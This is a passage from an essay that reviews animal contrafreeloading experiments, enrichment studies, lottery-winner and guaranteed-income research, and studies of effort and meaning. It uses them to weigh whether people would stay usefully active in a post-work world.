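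Smith and colleagues think that an animal is more likely to contrafreeload when the task feels like play. The best evidence for this comes from trials with empty cups. Before the main experiment, when neither cup held food, every kea chose the cup with the lid at least half the time. Later, three birds chose a lidded cup they could see was empty over a free sultana, their least favourite food, in at least half of the trials. This supports the value-of-acting argument better than most choices between two portions of food, because the birds had no hidden food to discover. Habit could also explain their choices, since they had often found food under lids. In addition, one of the three had no upper beak and found some foods hard to handle.

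### Effects on welfare

An animal's choice to work does not show that the work improves its life. The animal may have only dull alternatives, or it may return to the task compulsively. To find out whether enrichment helps, researchers have to measure something else, such as pacing or feather condition.

The grey parrot study included such a measure. Among the birds that damaged their feathers, those that used the pipes more tended to grow better plumage, but with only ten birds the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.56, p = 0.091). Even a significant correlation would not show that foraging improved the plumage, because birds that were already recovering might forage more. The birds with damaged feathers also chose the pipes less than the healthy ones did, so if foraging does help, the animals that need it most may be the least inclined to choose it.

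Some studies did find improvements. In *Cognitive Foraging Enrichment (but Not Non-Cognitive Enrichment) Improved Several Longer-Term Welfare Indicators*, Clegg, Domingues and colleagues (2023) studied 11 zoo dolphins over eight weeks, giving them problem-solving devices in some weeks and simpler objects in others. The dolphins showed less stereotypic behaviour and more interest in training during the problem-solving weeks. In *Environmental enrichment for zoo bears*, hiding food in objects reduced one black bear's median pacing time from 150 minutes a day to 20, but a mechanical feeder had no such effect.

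Other results are weaker. Eight zoo bears explored more when their food came in enrichment devices (Wagman, Lukas and colleagues, 2018, *A work-for-food enrichment program increases exploration and decreases stereotypies*). Despite the paper's title, the fall in abnormal behaviour was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Puzzles made lion tamarins forage for longer but did not significantly change their grooming or activity (Pipolo, Chen and colleagues, *Short-Term Puzzle Feeder Enrichment Increases Food Engagement but Not Stress-Related Behaviour*). Scattering brown bears' food instead of piling it up did not significantly change any behaviour (Grandia, Van Dijk and Koene, 2001, *Stimulating Natural Behavior in Captive Bears*). Duncan and Pillay (2025), who reviewed research on primates in *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment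 Efficacy in Captive Primates*, warn that enrichment can do harm.

These studies also test something different from contrafreeloading experiments. Wagman's bears received their diets in the devices, so they had to work to eat. If that was good for them, it better supports the idea that people benefit from having a job than the idea that people would find something to do without one. An animal that prefers free food may still benefit from a food puzzle. Rothkoff and colleagues make this point about dogs, and do not advise owners to give up snuffle mats.

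Activities designed for people face some of the same problems as puzzles designed for animal enclosures. *The enriched mind* describes a maze that gorillas used for up to two hours without losing interest, but somebody else had built it and put the peanuts in. Designers can also misjudge what others want. Fernandez and Martin report that the foods caregivers choose for people and animals often poorly match the preferences shown in tests, which zoos borrowed from clinics and schools. An animal can only use or ignore what its keeper provides, but most adults can also say what is wrong with an activity, change its rules or invent another. The artificial purposes that Bostrom describes would require them to do so.

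## Evidence from people who need not work

### Children offered free marbles and sweets

A few psychologists have repeated the contrafreeloading experiment with people, mostly young children. Mishima (2016), in *A review of researches on animal's "work"*, describes an experiment with children aged five and six that Singh published in 1970. A lever on one side of the room delivered marbles when a child pressed it, and a chair on the other side delivered marbles while a child sat on it. The children could not use both at once, and they could take their marbles home or swap them for toys. They got 63% of their marbles from the lever, so as a group they preferred to work.

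That figure is a share of all the marbles, so a few keen children could have raised it a lot. Mishima's figure for Jensen's rats is more useful because it counts individuals, 44% of whom earned more than half of their food. Sitting in the chair may also not have been the easier option, because many five-year-olds find it hard to sit still. Mishima has a similar doubt about experiments in which free food arrives at intervals, since animals often do something while they wait, and it is hard to tell whether that takes less effort than the task.

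Singh also tested rats, and removed the advantage of a full cup by giving them free food at the average rate at which they could earn it. The rats preferred to work, and did so equally whether a pellet required 1, 3 or 11 presses. Other rats may therefore have lost interest in a demanding lever because it fed them slowly, not because it tired them. But in 1974 Morgan used similar equipment and found that rats preferred the free food.

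Children seem to lose interest in working as the work increases. Fox (1971), in *Children's Degree of Work Preference Versus "Freeloading"*, offered twelve children aged three to six a tray of sweets and a bar they could press for the same sweets. When the bar required more presses, they pressed it less and took more from the tray. Fox concluded that children prefer to work as long as the work is not too demanding. Carder and Berkowitz concluded the same about rats.

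There is less evidence about adults. Luck Lab mentions that people will work for coins when free coins are available, but gives no figures. *On the Generality of Preference for Contingent Reinforcement* (Gover, Hanley and Ruppel, 2021) reviews research on whether people prefer rewards that depend on what they do. Both people and animals have shown this preference, but the paper notes that nobody had yet described how general it is in people.

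The experiments on children provide some human evidence for the post-work argument, but they do not show that the disposition to contrafreeload lasts. Singh thought contrafreeloading was a form of exploration through which an animal finds out what it can do. A child using a marble machine for the first time has much more to find out than an adult who has done the same job for twenty years.

### Reasons to be busy

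In *Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness* (2010), Hsee, Yang and Wang proposed that people dread idleness but need a reason to be busy. They tested this on college students (Chicago Booth Review, *Idle Trap*, 2013), nearly a hundred of them according to Big Think.

The students put their belongings aside, filled in a survey and then had 15 minutes before the next one. They could hand in the first survey just outside the room and wait, or hand it in at a farther place, a round trip of 12 to 15 minutes on foot. They received a sweet either way. When both places offered the same sweets, 32% of the students chose the walk. When one place offered milk chocolate and the other dark chocolate, 59% did.

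The choice between identical chocolates is the closer match to contrafreeloading, and 32% of the students took the option that required more effort. When the chocolates differed, 59% did. Hsee and colleagues think that the different chocolate gave others an excuse for a walk they already wanted, but some of them may simply have wanted the other chocolate. The experimenters swapped the chocolates for half of the students, so about half would have had their favourite at the far place. If 32% would have walked anyway and the rest would have walked only for their favourite, then 32% + (0.5 × 68%) = 66% would have walked, which is more than the 59% who did. So taste alone could explain the increase if most students cared enough about chocolate.

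The students who walked said they had felt happier during the break than those who waited. Happier people might have been more inclined to walk, so in a second experiment the researchers told the students where to go. Those sent to the farther place were again happier. The researchers also described the choice to another group, and most people in it predicted that walking would feel better. The students who stayed put probably knew this too, but seem to have lacked a reason to walk.

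These results concern mood over a quarter of an hour. The World Database of Happiness, a catalogue of happiness research, excludes the study by Hsee and colleagues from its archive of findings on the ground that it used no valid measure of happiness. The students also waited without their belongings, so they had little to do besides walk, much like an animal in a bare box with a lever. Students with their phones might have been less eager to walk or less unhappy to wait.

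Hsee suggests that a city with many unemployed residents might benefit from building a bridge it doesn't need, because people with nothing to do may turn to fighting or crime. This argument for giving people tasks assumes that many would not find their own, which is hard to reconcile with the post-work argument.

### The effort paradox

Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, in *Effort paradox redux*, describe effort as paradoxical because people and other animals usually avoid it as unpleasant and taxing, but also value it and sometimes seek it out.

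There is strong evidence that people avoid mental effort. An analysis of many earlier studies, reported by PsyPost, found that nearly every group tested experienced it as unpleasant. The researchers expected university graduates to be an exception, since their effort had probably been rewarded in the past, but graduates disliked it too. People in Asia disliked it slightly less than people in Europe and North America. However, experimenters set most of the tasks, and people might feel differently about difficult things they have chosen to do.

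Effort can add value by making its reward seem better. Mishima describes an experiment in which Clement and colleagues (2000) had pigeons peck a white disk either once or 20 times before a coloured disk gave them a chance of food. The colour depended on the number of pecks. When the pigeons later had to choose between the two colours, they preferred the one that had followed 20 pecks. Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results, and in some the pigeons avoided that colour. Even where the effect appears, the pigeons had not chosen to peck 20 times. People can likewise be proud of what they worked for and still choose the easier option next time.

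Effort can also make an activity feel more meaningful. In *Experimental evidence that exerting effort increases meaning*, Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht (2025) varied how much effort a task took and asked people how meaningful they found it. Meaning rose with moderate effort and fell when the task took too much. Because the researchers set the difficulty, the result is not just due to hard-working people choosing harder tasks. Zohar and colleagues base the inverted U they describe on this finding.

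A task can be unpleasant while it lasts and still seem worthwhile, so the two halves of the paradox do not contradict each other. For life after work, it matters whether people choose tasks by how they feel at the time or by how worthwhile they seem. If people choose by how a task will feel in the next ten minutes, they may avoid activities they would have found meaningful.

People differ in how much meaning they find in effort. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, a set of five studies with 3,323 people, including students and military veterans, identifies this as a stable trait. People with more of it pursue demanding activities more, and the trait is closely related to industriousness. Individual rats and budgerigars also varied widely in contrafreeloading. An average may therefore be a poor guide to life after work, when some people might take up one difficult project after another and others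 might do very little.

The effort does not have to come from a job either. In *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life*, Campbell, Depow and colleagues (2025) report five studies with 2,569 people, which suggest that demanding leisure can make up for some of the purpose people lose as they spend less time at work. But people who choose demanding leisure may already be the ones who find effort meaningful.

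### Lottery winners

Lottery winners often keep their jobs, and Luck compared those who do to rats that press a lever for food when free food is available. *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* (Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, 2004) reports that about 85% of the 117 American winners surveyed had continued working. Those who considered work an important part of their lives were less likely to quit. The survey had no comparison group, and some prizes were too small to live on permanently.

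*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) uses Swedish records to compare people who won different amounts in lotteries. Chance decides the size of a prize, so differences in what the winners do afterwards are probably due to the money. Winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, so a $100,000 prize reduced them by about $1,100 a year. The fall began at once, persisted, and was similar for men and women and across ages.

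American estimates vary more. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) studied Massachusetts lottery winners who received their prizes in yearly instalments, and found that earnings fell by about 11 cents for each dollar received. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) used a much larger set of American records and found a fall of about 50 cents per dollar of unearned income. If someone starts to receive $20,000 a year, their yearly earnings would fall by $2,200 under the first estimate and $10,000 under the second. The larger drop is a substantial withdrawal from work, but the person would typically still earn something.

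Earnings are an imperfect measure of activity. A lottery winner who moves from a law firm to a badly paid job at a theatre earns less but may be just as busy, and one who leaves work to raise children disappears from the earnings records.

*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) reports a survey of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not won them, and the difference did not fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Much of the extra satisfaction concerned money, so this finding does not show that the winners had found better ways to spend their time.

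### A thousand dollars a month

Lottery players are not typical of everyone, and a windfall is not a regular income. A trial run by the research organisation OpenResearch comes closer to a basic income. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. Their paper, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), reports the results.

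The share of people in the labour market was 2 percentage points lower in the group that received $1,000 a month than in the comparison group. This is a net difference that includes people who would otherwise have started working, so it does not mean that 2% of recipients stopped working, as is sometimes reported. Recipients worked on average 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, or about 70 hours a year, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' own incomes were about $1,500 a year lower, which is an eighth of the $12,000 a year they received and close to the estimate from Massachusetts.

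The largest share of the freed time went to leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of people's jobs and no significant increase in education overall, although younger participants may have studied more. In a companion paper on health, the researchers found that stress fell considerably at first but that the improvement did not last.

Iso-Ahola and Baumeister (2023), in *Leisure and meaning in life*, point out that leisure ranges from deeply engaging activities to trivial ones, and that its most common form is watching television. They think leisure gives life meaning to the extent that it provides purpose, a sense of value, the feeling of being effective, and self-worth. *On Time, Leisure, and Health in Retirement* rejects the common view that leisure is idleness, and notes that scholars often define it as activity that people choose freely and find meaningful.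 Time-use records count both an extra hour with a friend and an extra hour of television as leisure, so the trial cannot show how much of the new leisure was worthwhile.

The trial is good evidence about how $1,000 a month affects people who mostly still need a job, but much weaker evidence about post-work life. Few people can live on $12,000 a year, and the participants knew the payments would stop after three years, so anyone who quit would soon have had to find work again. Participants who quit would also have had free days while most of their friends were at work, whereas in post-work life their friends would be free too.

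### Two readings of the same figures

One can read the lottery studies and the trial as support for the post-work argument. Most of the surveyed winners kept working, and people who received $1,000 a month gave up little more than an hour of work a week. On this reading, people are like Jensen's rats and stay active even when they are given what they could work for.

But the same figures show that the more unearned money people get, the less they earn, and that the time they gain goes mainly to leisure. The Swedish winners were also content. On this reading, a job is mostly a burden that people bear for the money, and they cut back only as far as the money allowed.

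The trial cannot distinguish between these readings, because people who need their wages will keep working under either one. Large lottery prizes are a better test, and the American estimate of 50 cents per dollar supports the second reading more strongly than the Swedish estimate does. The second reading threatens the post-work argument less than it seems to, because the argument predicts worthwhile activity. A person who leaves a warehouse job to coach a football team confirms that prediction, but someone who keeps the job out of boredom does not. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know what winners of very large prizes do all day and what they think of it, which employment records do not show.

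### What a job provides besides pay

Even people who keep working without needing the money may not be showing the disposition that the animal experiments measure. A job brings status, company, a routine and the knowledge that somebody is relying on you, none of which a rat alone in a box gets from pressing a lever. Culture also matters. Mishima cites the view that Buddhism and Christianity helped create the belief that work is valuable in itself. A lottery winner may go back to the office to see colleagues, or because neighbours look down on people who do nothing.

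In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of work separately from the effect of pay. They divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups, which received paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than money alone did. When asked, 66% of those with work said they would continue for a while without pay.

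This evidence is stronger than contrafreeloading in one respect. Neuringer's pigeons nearly stopped pecking when it no longer brought food, but most of these refugees would have worked for no wage, so the work must have given them something besides money. However, a refugee camp offers few other occupations, and rats with little else to do also worked more. The refugees had not thought up the work themselves.

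Being needed may be the hardest of these goods to replace. Hidden Brain's *Doing it the Hard Way* lists running a marathon and caring for a sick child among the difficult things that people do anyway. A marathon is an artificial purpose of the kind Bostrom describes, so a runner can always take on another. A parent sits up at night because the child needs someone, and would gladly do without the difficulty. Many jobs are at least a little like caring for the child, because a nurse or a bus driver can see that others would be worse off if nobody turned up. If machines could do those jobs as well as people do, people could still choose to do them, but they would know that nobody was depending on them.
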